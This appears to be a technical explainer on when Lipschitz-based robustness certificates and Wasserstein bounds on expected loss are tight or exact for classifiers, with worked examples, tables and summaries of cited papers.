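# When Lipschitz Bounds on Adversarial Robustness Are Tight

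## What does a Lipschitz certificate promise, and what does it mean for it to be tight?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a different answer. For an image classifier, the change can be too small for a person to see. A robustness certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a certain distance of a particular input can change the model's prediction. Lipschitz certificates derive that distance from the Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function can change.

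Lipschitz certificates are attractive because they take little computation. Deciding exactly whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction is NP-complete for networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes exact answers impractical for large networks. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one evaluation of the network, once we have a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. However, the certificate is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and it can be much smaller than the true distance.

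### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier computes a score function, a continuous map from the input to one number per class, and predicts the class with the largest number. The margin at an input is the top score minus the runner-up score. Inputs where the top two scores tie form the decision boundary. The predicted class jumps at this boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, therefore define the constant for the score function, and "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose score function has a finite Lipschitz constant.

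The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that ℓ∞ perturbations change every feature a little, while ℓ1 perturbations concentrate on a few features, or even on one.

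Each norm has a dual norm. The dual norm of a weight vector w is the largest inner product of w with any perturbation δ whose size in the original norm is one. This is the most that a linear function with weights w can change per unit of perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other.

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest L for which

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

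holds for every pair of inputs. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it loosely as a bound on the slope of F. For a differentiable function on the whole input space, L is the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches anywhere. Any number above L satisfies the inequality too, so a certificate computed from an overestimate is still valid, only smaller.

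### The two-class certificate

With two classes, let F be the first score minus the second. The model predicts the first class where F is positive, and the decision boundary is the set where F is zero. Suppose that F(x) is positive, so that F(x) is the margin. For any perturbation δ, the Lipschitz inequality gives

F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − L · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than F(x)/L, so the certified radius is the margin divided by L.

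For example, the linear classifier F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has margin 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 at the input (2, 1). Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so L is the dual norm of (3, 4).

| Norm of the perturbation | L | Certified radius | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−5/7, −5/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |

Each perturbation in the last column has exactly the certified size and brings the score to zero, so the certificate equals the true distance in all three norms. Hein and Andriushchenko note that their bound, which uses the same dual norms, is attained in this way for every linear classifier, with any number of classes.

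For more than two classes, we can repeat the argument for each rival class, using a separate constant for the difference between the top score and that rival's score. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls these margin Lipschitz constants. We can also use one constant, L, for the whole vector of scores, but then we have to allow for the top score falling while the runner-up rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the radius in this case as the margin divided by 2^(1−1/p) · L, with inputs and outputs both measured in the ℓp norm. The factor 2^(1−1/p) is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

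The second route can understate the radius even in the linear example. If the classifier's scores are 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and 0, the ℓ2 constant of the score vector is 5, so the radius is 5/(5√2), or about 0.71. If the scores are instead F/2 and −F/2, the predictions are the same everywhere, but the constant drops to about 3.54 and the radius returns to 1.

### Why a large margin is not enough

Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first is a ResNet-56, a conventional deep image network, trained without controlling its Lipschitz constant. Its margin at the image is 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 in pixel space. The second is a 1-Lipschitz network, in which every layer is built so that the whole network's Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Its certified radius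 at the same image is about 0.24.

By the formula above, a radius of 0.24 with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. The 1-Lipschitz network thus has roughly a thirtieth of the ResNet's margin but more than three times its distance to the boundary. The ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance along the path to the boundary, so any valid Lipschitz constant for that margin must be at least that large. The ResNet's 0.07 is the length of a path that reaches the boundary, while 0.24 is a proven minimum, so the true distance for the 1-Lipschitz network may be larger. One image is only an illustration, but it shows why the margin has to be read together with the constant.

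A model can also be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network trained with aggressive data augmentation, which may be robust but offer no way to certify that robustness. Conversely, a linear classifier with tiny margins has certificates that are easy to compute but nearly useless, because they cover only tiny perturbations.

### Tight for the class, exact for the model

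A certifier is *sound* if it never certifies an input that some allowed perturbation can flip, and *vacuous* if it certifies no input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* uses both terms. A program that always returns a radius of zero is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. It is harder to get a sound bound close to the true value. "Tight" refers to two different claims here.

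A bound is *tight for the class* if some model consistent with the information the bound uses meets it with equality. The two-class certificate uses only the margin m, the constant L and the norm. A linear score that equals m at the input and falls at rate L in its steepest direction is consistent with this information and reaches zero at distance m/L. No radius larger than m/L is therefore safe to certify from this information alone, so the certificate is tight for the class of all score functions with constant L.

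A bound is *exact for the model* if it equals the true value for the given model and input. This property is much stronger than the first, which does not imply it.

A certified radius computed only from the margin and the Lipschitz constant can be exact for one model and far too small for another. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the score is −1 to the left of −0.1, 1 to the right of 0.1, and 10t in between. The decision boundary is at t = 0. At t = 2 the margin is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, so the certified radius is 0.1, but the true distance to the boundary is 2, twenty times as large. The linear score 10t − 19 has the same margin at t = 2 and the same Lipschitz constant, so its certified radius must also be 0.1. This radius is exact because the linear score crosses zero at t = 1.9.

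There are two remedies for the ramp. One is to use more information. Hein and Andriushchenko replace the global constant with a local one, the steepest slope within a ball around the input, and cap the radius at the size of that ball. If its corners are slightly rounded, the ramp is flat within about 1.9 of t = 2, and their bound certifies a radius of about 1.9. They argue that the problem is general, because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and the global constant reflects only the transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

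The other remedy is to change the score without changing the decisions. The score t has the same sign as the ramp everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its margin at t = 2 is 2, so the global certificate gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. This score is a signed distance function: its absolute value is the distance to the boundary, and its sign shows which side the point is on.

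### Perturbing a whole distribution

The same kind of bound applies when the inputs shift as a population. It requires a distance between probability distributions, and the Wasserstein distance provides one. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. For order p, moving a unit of mass over a distance d costs d^p, and the Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the cheapest total cost:

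W_p(P, Q) = (min over transport plans of the average of ‖x − x′‖^p)^(1/p).

For infinite p it is the largest distance that any mass has to move under the best plan.

Let P put half its mass at 0 and half at 10. Let Q put half at 1 and half at 11, so that both points move by 1. Let R put half at 0 and half at 12, so that one point stays and the other moves by 2. At order 1, both Q and R are at distance 1 from P. Q remains at distance 1 at order 2 and at infinite order, while R's distance grows to √2 and then 2. An adversary that can move each input by at most 1 (a pointwise perturbation) could produce Q but not R, while one that can move inputs by at most 1 on average (a distributional perturbation) could produce either.

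If a loss function has Lipschitz constant L, its expected value changes by at most L times the order-1 distance:

|E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss]| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q).

Kuhn and colleagues obtain this from a duality theorem for the Wasserstein distance. The constant here is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, not of the scores. For the loss 3t, the expected loss rises by 3 under both Q and R, which equals the bound. For a loss that equals 3t up to t = 10 and is flat afterwards, the constant is still 3, but the expected loss rises by only 1.5 under Q and not at all under R.

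So the two senses of tightness also apply to the Lipschitz bound on worst-case expected loss. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, describes this bound as tight for linear models and often conservative otherwise, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists logistic regression among the problems where it is exact.

### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same throughout the certified ball, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong at an input, it remains wrong throughout the ball, as Brau and colleagues stress. The usual measure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Computing it requires labels, so it describes performance on a test set, not whether a single new prediction can be trusted.

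*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) used this gap to attack classifiers. The attack changes an image in ways that are large in norm but visually subtle, so the result lies outside the original's certified ball. In one case, a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image (randomized smoothing) mislabelled the altered image. It certified the wrong label with a radius of 0.24, compared with only 0.13 for the original image, and both certificates were valid.

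A prediction that is correct at the centre of the ball can be wrong elsewhere inside it if the true class changes but the prediction does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a model of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius so that people would read them as something else. The model's predictions matched human labels on 60% of the images from an automated procedure and on 12% of those made by hand. The certificate was still valid, but its radius was larger than the distance over which the labels stay the same, and a tighter bound would not have changed that.

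### Where the slack enters

A certificate can fall short of the robustness one might hope for because of the score function, the computed constant, the architecture, the threat model or the data.

The slack in the ramp example came from the score function, which did not grow steadily with distance from the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant was correct, and the boundary was as good as any other.

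Software rarely finds the true L of a deep network. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers, which Luo and colleagues describe as easy to compute but typically loose. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) estimated how much looseness each step introduces for a network trained without regularization. The computed constant was about 39.9 times the largest slope they could find. Replacing that global slope with a local one tightened the bound by a factor of only 1.13, and the local bound still differed from the smallest adversarial perturbation they found by a factor of 1.82. The slopes are underestimates, since a search can miss the steepest point, so the split between the steps is approximate. Still, most of the looseness for that network came from computing the constant. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that later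 methods reduce such looseness by controlling the constant during training and building the certificate into the training objective.

Controlling a network's Lipschitz constant restricts the functions it can represent, and the restriction depends on the architecture. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) constructs datasets of d-dimensional binary vectors on which some 1-Lipschitz function certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2, but no network made of norm-bounded linear layers and ordinary elementwise activations can certify more than 1/(2d).

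The threat model is mismatched when the bound covers more perturbations than the adversary can make. In the two-point example, a bound over everything within order-1 distance 1 of P has to hold for R, even if the adversary can't move any input by 2.

If two inputs with different labels lie a distance c apart, no classifier can label both correctly and have a radius above c/2 at both. Conversely, if all differently labelled points in a finite dataset are at least c apart, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* shows that some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c certifies each point up to radius c/2.

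## When does the certified radius equal the true distance to the decision boundary?

The two-class certificate divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant. To see how far this radius can fall below the true distance for a particular model, it helps to start with the least robust score function with a given margin and constant.

### The cone

Suppose a score function F has the value m > 0 at an input x and Lipschitz constant L. The cone

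g(z) = m − L · ‖z − x‖

has the same value at x. It is also L-Lipschitz, because the distances from x to two points z and z′ can differ by at most ‖z − z′‖. It reaches zero at every point at distance m/L from x and is negative beyond.

The Lipschitz inequality gives F(z) ≥ g(z) for every z, so the cone g is the lowest score function with this margin and constant. A certificate computed only from m and L must also hold for the cone, so in any norm it cannot extend past distance m/L in any direction. The cone reaches zero at that distance in every direction, whereas the linear score of the previous section does so only in its steepest direction. The cone therefore rules out a larger certified region of any shape, not only a larger ball.

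Turning the cone upside down gives the score m + L · ‖z − x‖, which has the same margin and constant but never reaches zero, so the prediction never changes. The same margin and constant are therefore compatible with any true distance from m/L to infinity.

### The factor for several classes

When one constant L covers the whole score vector, the certificate from the previous section divides the margin by 2^(1−1/p) · L. To see where the extra factor comes from, let c be the predicted class, j a rival, and Δ the vector of changes in the scores when the input moves by δ. The gap between the two scores changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, which is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Luo and colleagues bound this with Hölder's inequality: an inner product is at most the ℓp norm of one vector times the ℓq norm of the other, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.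 The ℓq norm of the vector with entries 1 and −1 is 2^(1/q), so

|Δ_c − Δ_j| ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖Δ‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p.

The prediction cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than the margin. Since 1/q equals 1 − 1/p, this gives the earlier radius.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the same bound in a way that also shows when it holds with equality. Suppose the top score falls by r and the rival rises by D − r, closing the gap by D. The sum r^p + (D − r)^p is smallest at r = D/2, so an equal split closes the gap with the least change in the score vector. In ℓ2, closing a gap of 1 by lowering the top score alone takes a change of length 1, while an equal split takes 0.71. In ℓ1, every split requires the same size of change, so there is no penalty for having several classes. In ℓ∞, both scores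 can change by the full amount at once.

The extremal construction follows directly. Take

f_c(z) = m/2 − a · ‖z − x‖ and f_j(z) = −m/2 + a · ‖z − x‖, with a = L / 2^(1/p),

and let the other scores be constants below −m/2. Moving a distance t away from x changes the score vector by 2^(1/p) · a · t = L · t in the ℓp norm, so its constant is L. The gap is m − 2at, which reaches zero at t = m / (2^(1/q) · L). The factor is therefore tight for the class of all score vectors with constant L.

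The certified radius can also equal the true distance for ordinary classifiers. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes a network whose score for each class is minus the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training example of that class. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with one example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. The scores are −|t| and −|t − 10|, and the score vector has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant 1. At t = 0, the margin is 10 and the certified radius is 10/2 = 5, which is exactly the distance to the midpoint where the classes tie. At t = −4, the true distance is 9, but the certified radius is still 5 because moving from 0 to −4 lowers both scores by 4 and leaves the margin at 10.

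### One constant or one for each pair

A weaker assumption about the scores requires dividing the margin by a larger number. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of 1-Lipschitz network under the ℓ2 norm. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 if the score vector as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, and the margin divided by 2 if only each score separately is. The construction above with a = 1 meets the second bound.

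More information helps. If L_cj is the separate constant for the difference f_c − f_j, the rival-by-rival certificate from the previous section is

min over rivals j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_cj.

By Hölder's inequality, L_cj is at most 2^(1/q) · L, so this radius is never smaller than the one from a single constant. For differentiable scores, L_cj is at most the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_c − f_j. Brau and colleagues note in their tutorial that this maximum is the denominator of Hein and Andriushchenko's bound.

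The difference can be large. For example, suppose a classifier with a one-dimensional input t gives class A a score of t, class B a score of 0.8t and class C a score of 2 − t. At t = 5, the scores are 5, 4 and −3.

| Rival | Gap | Constant for the pair | Gap / constant | True distance to the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The pairwise certificate is 4, which is exact. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector is √(1 + 0.64 + 1), or about 1.62, so the single-constant certificate is 1/(√2 · 1.62), or about 0.44. It combines the small gap to the runner-up, B, with a constant that comes largely from C, and B is not the class with the nearest boundary.

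According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, nearly all Lipschitz-based methods use the √2 test, although a tighter variant exists. Some of the looseness in published ℓ2 certificates may therefore come from the formula rather than the network.

### When the certificate is exact for one model

Suppose a two-class model's score F has Lipschitz constant L. Let x be an input with F(x) = m > 0, and let x* be the nearest point on the decision boundary, at distance d from x. The certified radius m/L equals d exactly when F falls at rate L along the whole segment from x to x*.

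One direction is immediate, because a score that falls at rate L over a length d and ends at zero must have started at m = Ld.

Conversely, suppose m = Ld and take a point z on the segment at distance t from x. The Lipschitz inequality between x and z gives F(z) ≥ m − Lt. Since F(x*) = 0 and z is at distance d − t from x*, the inequality between z and x* gives F(z) ≤ L(d − t) = m − Lt. So F(z) = m − Lt at every point of the segment.

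The ratio of the certified radius to the true distance is (m/d)/L, where m/d is the average rate at which the score falls along the shortest segment to the boundary and L is the fastest rate anywhere. For the ramp in the previous section, these rates are 0.5 and 10, so the certified radius is one twentieth of the true distance. A steep slope away from the shortest segment raises L without bringing the boundary closer.

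With several classes and pairwise Lipschitz constants, the certified radius is exact only if the gap to the class with the nearest boundary closes at the full rate its constant allows, and no other rival class has a smaller ratio of gap to constant. A rival with a more distant boundary can have a smaller ratio if its constant is loose, which makes the certified radius smaller than the true distance.

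This condition is hard to check directly because finding the shortest segment is as hard as finding the true distance. Exact solvers for ReLU networks rely on the networks' piecewise-linear structure, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out that networks with differentiable activations lack this structure. The alternative is to choose a score function that satisfies the condition by design.

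### Signed distance functions

The score t that replaced the ramp was a signed distance function, and using such a function as the score also works for other two-class decision rules. If the function has Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius at every input is the function's absolute value, which is the true distance to the decision boundary.

The proof that the constant is 1 has two cases. If x and y lie on the same side, one can reach the boundary from x by going to y first and then to the boundary point nearest y, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If they lie on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most ‖x − y‖.

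*The Price of Robustness* (2026) states this result for any bounded, path-connected set of inputs, measuring the distance to the nearest input of the other class. That is too general, because the second case needs the straight segment to stay inside the set. For example, in a U-shaped set with one class in each arm, two points facing each other across a gap of width 1 have signed distances 1 and −1. These distances differ by 2, although the points are only 1 apart. The problem does not arise for convex sets, such as the box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

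*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) uses the signed distance function to show that a Lipschitz constraint need not restrict a classifier's decisions. Any two-class rule whose class regions are closed sets can be reproduced by a 1-Lipschitz score. As an illustration, the paper trains a 1-Lipschitz network to fit the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, which has a nearly fractal outline. The constraint limits only the slope of the score, so it does not restrict the shape of the boundary, though this does not settle which architectures can represent such scores.

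When the score F equals the signed distance to the decision boundary, an attacker can also use it to find the nearest boundary point. Wherever F is differentiable, its gradient has length 1 and points directly towards or away from that point, so the perturbation −F(x)∇F(x) reaches the boundary in one step. This makes the attack faster, but it doesn't let the attacker succeed with a smaller perturbation than was already possible.

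The same paper extends the construction to several classes. The winning class's score is the distance d to the decision boundary and every other score is 0, so the margin is d. The whole score vector has ℓ2 constant 1, so the single-constant certificate is d/√2, about 29% too small. Each pairwise difference also has constant 1, so the pairwise certificate is exactly d. The √2 is unnecessary here because only one score changes at a time.

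### The unit-gradient condition

A designer who doesn't know the decision boundary in advance cannot write down its signed distance function, but can try to build one of that function's local properties into a network. Under the ℓ2 norm, the gradient of a signed distance function has length 1 almost everywhere, which is a case of the Eikonal equation, ‖∇F‖ = 1. A 1-Lipschitz score only has to satisfy ‖∇F‖ ≤ 1. If its gradient is shorter than 1 along part of the shortest path to the boundary, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

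Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove a partial converse. If F is smooth and has a unit gradient on an open set that contains the decision boundary, then F equals the signed distance in some neighbourhood of the boundary. They follow the gradient from an input x towards the boundary. F changes by exactly 1 per unit of length along this path and cannot change faster along any other, so this is the shortest path to the boundary and its length is |F(x)|.

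The result covers only a neighbourhood because the only functions that are smooth with a unit gradient everywhere are affine (linear plus a constant). A curved boundary therefore forces a kink somewhere. For example, the score ‖x‖ − 1, which is the signed distance to the unit sphere, has a kink at the centre. Its certificate is still exact everywhere, including at the kink.

Other kinks make the certificate inexact. Suppose a score on a line equals t up to t = 1, falls at rate 1 until t = 1.5, and then rises at rate 1 again. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the two kinks. At t = 3 the score is 2, so the certified radius is 2, but the only boundary point is t = 0, which is 3 away. A unit gradient almost everywhere is therefore not enough to make the certificate exact.

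### Networks built to output distances

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues call a multi-class model a *signed distance classifier* if every difference f_i − f_j equals the signed distance to the set where the two scores are equal. The margin then equals the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, with no factor of √2.

This definition can be met only if the input has at least C − 1 dimensions. The pairwise differences must all have unit gradients, so the gradients of the C scores must all be at distance 1 from each other. For example, no three-class signed distance classifier exists on a line, because three slopes cannot all differ by 1. Ten-class image classifiers have thousands of input dimensions, so they meet this requirement.

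The network approximates the definition by giving every pairwise difference between outputs a unit gradient almost everywhere. All layers except the last preserve the length of gradients by using orthogonal weights and activations such as the absolute value. In the last layer, any two rows of the weight matrix differ by a vector of length 1.

They compared this design with three 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. For correctly classified images, they divided the certificate by the distance to the nearest adversarial input that a costly search could find. The averages were:

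| Network | Normalized inputs, no limit on pixel values | Raw inputs, pixel values kept in range |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unit-gradient networks | 0.96 | 0.70–0.71 |

A search can only overestimate the true distance, so these ratios may be slightly too low. The 1-Lipschitz networks' certificates include the factor of √2, but dropping it would raise their best ratio only from 0.52 to about 0.74, so the formula explains at most part of the difference. The rest is consistent with the networks' scores falling too slowly on the way to the boundary.

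The threat model could plausibly explain the fall from 0.96 to about 0.7. The nearest boundary point may have pixel values that no real image can have, but the certificate still has to account for it. However, the networks in the two columns also had different inputs, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

The unit-gradient design reduced accuracy. With normalized inputs, its best version reached 72.7%, compared with 79.0% for the best 1-Lipschitz network. With raw inputs, the gap was smaller, 70.6% against 72.2%. Enlarging the images to 256 × 256 pixels raised the unit-gradient network's accuracy to 78.5%, since its later layers otherwise have very little spatial detail.

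A network can also learn the distance through its training objective. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to anomaly detection, where the training data contain only normal examples, in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They generate artificial anomalies near the edge of the normal region and train a 1-Lipschitz network to separate them from the normal examples. The loss rewards high scores on normal points and low scores on anomalies, with an extra penalty for any point that misses a margin m.

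They prove that the 1-Lipschitz function that minimizes this loss is the signed distance to the edge of the normal region, shifted by m. The reason is easiest to see when the penalty is strong enough to enforce the margins. Anomalies then score at most −m and begin at a distance 2m outside the region. A normal point at depth s is s + 2m away from the nearest anomaly, so a 1-Lipschitz score there can be at most s + m, and the loss pushes the score up to this maximum.

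On two-dimensional test problems, the network's output was close to the true signed distance. A conventional network's output exceeded 1,000 in magnitude, and its steepest measured slopes ranged from 27 to 1,421. Results on images were mixed. AUROC, the probability that a random normal example scores above a random anomaly (50% for guessing), averaged 95.5% on handwritten digits but only 57.4% on CIFAR-10. It barely exceeded 55% for a network trained on cats with dogs as anomalies. The paper suggests that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how unusual an image is. If so, a more exact certificate would not help, because it would only give a more precise distance to a badly placed boundary.

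### The same decisions with a different score

Sometimes the certified radius is too small only because of how the score is scaled, and tightening it doesn't require training a new network. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the score is tanh(x), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1, so L = 1. At x = 3 the margin is tanh(3), so the certified radius is about 0.995, but the true distance is 3 because the decision boundary is at x = 0. The certified radius can never exceed 1, however far the input is from the boundary.

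Applying the inverse of tanh to the score gives x. The inverse is increasing and maps zero to zero, so it preserves the sign of the score and therefore every decision. The Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the margin at x = 3 is now 3, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

Rescaling the score can also make the certificate looser. The score tanh(kx) has Lipschitz constant k, so its certificate at x = 3 is tanh(3k)/k. This is about 2.91 for k = 0.1, 0.995 for k = 1 and 0.1 for k = 10. As k grows, the certificate shrinks towards zero, while the true distance remains 3.

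Rescaling the scores can change the certified radius only if the rescaling is nonlinear. Multiplying them by a positive number multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues use this to turn any network with Lipschitz constant L into a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions by dividing its scores by L, though this alone does not make any prediction easier to certify.

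The tanh example resembles a common step in practice, converting a classifier's scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(F/2), where F is the difference between the scores. If F is the signed distance, a certificate computed from the scores is exact, while one computed from the probabilities can never exceed 2. Randomized smoothing involves a similar choice of scale, with the inverse of the normal distribution function in place of the inverse of tanh.

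Rescaling cannot always make certificates exact, because it treats all inputs with the same score alike. Suppose the score is x₁/(1 + x₂²) on a bounded region of the plane, with the decision boundary at x₁ = 0. The points (1, 0) and (2, 1) both have score 1, but their distances to the boundary are 1 and 2. Any function of this score gives both points the same certificate, which can be at most 1. Rescaling can make certificates exact everywhere only if the original score depends only on the signed distance to the boundary. In this example, the score x₁ gives the same decisions and is exact, but it cannot be computed from the old score alone.

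Whether the certified radius is exact therefore depends on the score function, even when the decisions stay the same. Two models can classify every input identically, and so have the same adversarial examples, while one has certified radii equal to the true distance and the other has certified radii close to zero. A small certified radius alone is not evidence that a classifier is easy to fool.

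## When is the optimal-transport bound on expected loss exact?

For any fixed P and Q, the Lipschitz bound on the change in expected loss, L · W₁(P, Q), is exact for some L-Lipschitz loss. But when someone tests a trained model, the loss and P are fixed, and there may be no Q at the allowed distance for which the bound is exact.

### Two fixed distributions

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem behind the bound. It equates the order-1 Wasserstein distance with the largest change in expectation that a Lipschitz function can show:

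max over L-Lipschitz functions f of (E_Q[f] − E_P[f]) = L · W₁(P, Q).

One half of the theorem has a short proof. Under any transport plan, f increases by at most L · ‖x′ − x‖ when a unit of mass moves from x to x′. Averaging over all the mass shows that E_Q[f] − E_P[f] is at most L times the average distance moved. The smallest average distance over all plans is W₁(P, Q), so the difference is at most L · W₁(P, Q).

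Some L-Lipschitz function also reaches this limit. For example, if P puts all its mass at one point a, the function is L · ‖x − a‖, the upside-down cone of the previous section. All the mass starts at a, so there is only one transport plan, and the function rises by L times the distance along every route in it.

In general, the extremal function depends on both distributions. Let P put all its mass at 0, and let Q put half at −1 and half at 1, so that W₁(P, Q) = 1. The expectation of |t| is 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the change equals the bound for L = 1. The function t also has Lipschitz constant 1, but its expectation is 0 under both distributions.

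The bound is exact only if the loss rises at the full rate L along every route in an optimal transport plan. The loss cannot rise faster than L on any route, so no route can make up for a shortfall on another. An exact certified radius requires a similar condition, but on only one segment.

The bound is therefore tight for the class of all L-Lipschitz losses.

### Passing both distributions through a model

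A model first turns inputs into scores, and the loss then turns scores into a penalty. If the map F from inputs to scores has Lipschitz constant L, each route of a transport plan becomes at most L times as long, so

W₁(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ L · W₁(P, Q),

where F(P) is the distribution of scores when the inputs follow P. Multiplying every input by L gives equality for every P and Q, because it stretches all distances by exactly L.

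Most maps stretch some directions more than others. The linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 from the first section has ℓ2 constant 5. Moving every input by (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1, raises every score by 5, but moving every input the same distance by (−0.8, 0.6) doesn't change the scores.

For linear scores, however, Wu, Li and Mao (2022) give an exact result for the whole Wasserstein ball in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Each input has a label of 1 or −1 that the adversary cannot change. They multiply the score β·x by the label, so a positive signed score means a correct prediction. If the input distribution can be anywhere within distance ε of P, the possible distributions of the signed score are exactly those within ε‖β‖\* of the original one, where ‖β‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. This holds for every order of the Wasserstein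 distance.

An adversary can produce every score distribution in the one-dimensional ball by moving inputs along a single direction. Let u be the unit vector along which the score rises fastest, so that β·u = ‖β‖\*. Moving an input by s/‖β‖\* along u shifts its score by s. The input moves 1/‖β‖\* times as far as the score, so a plan with transport cost ε‖β‖\* for the scores becomes a plan with transport cost ε for the inputs. In the example above, an adversary that can move inputs by 0.1 on average can produce every score distribution within 0.5 of the original.

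For a linear score, the search for the worst input distribution reduces exactly to a search over distributions on a line. Whether the worst expected loss reaches the Lipschitz bound depends on the shape of the loss along that line.

### A small mass moved a long way

Let R(ε) be the largest rise in expected loss over all distributions Q within order-1 distance ε of P. The Lipschitz bound is R(ε) ≤ Lε.

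The Huber loss illustrates how an adversary can approach the bound. This loss is half the squared error up to a threshold and linear beyond it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit the influence of outliers. With a threshold of 1, its slope never exceeds 1. Suppose all the data have an error of 0, where the slope is 0, and the adversary can shift the error by ε = 0.1 on average.

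| Share of the mass moved | Distance moved | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.095 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.0995 |

In every row, the adversary uses the whole budget of 0.1. The increase in expected loss approaches the Lipschitz bound of 0.1 as the adversary moves less mass a greater distance, but no distribution reaches it. Moving all the mass the same small distance increases the loss by only a twentieth of the bound.

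The same construction works for other losses and any P:

1. Choose a direction u of length 1 and a distance t larger than ε.
2. From every input x, move a share ε/t of its mass to x + tu and leave the rest in place.
3. The average distance moved is (ε/t) · t = ε, so the new distribution lies within the Wasserstein ball.
4. The expected loss rises by ε times the average of (ℓ(x + tu) − ℓ(x))/t, where ℓ is the loss.

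The last quotient is the average slope of the loss between x and x + tu. If it tends to L as t grows, the rise tends to Lε and the bound is exact. The limit doesn't depend on the starting point, because replacing x by another point at distance r changes the numerator by at most 2Lr, and this change divided by t tends to 0.

Liu and colleagues state a slightly more general condition. It requires a point z₀ and a sequence of points z whose distance from z₀ grows without bound, such that the average slope from z₀ to z tends to L. The points need not all lie in one direction from z₀.

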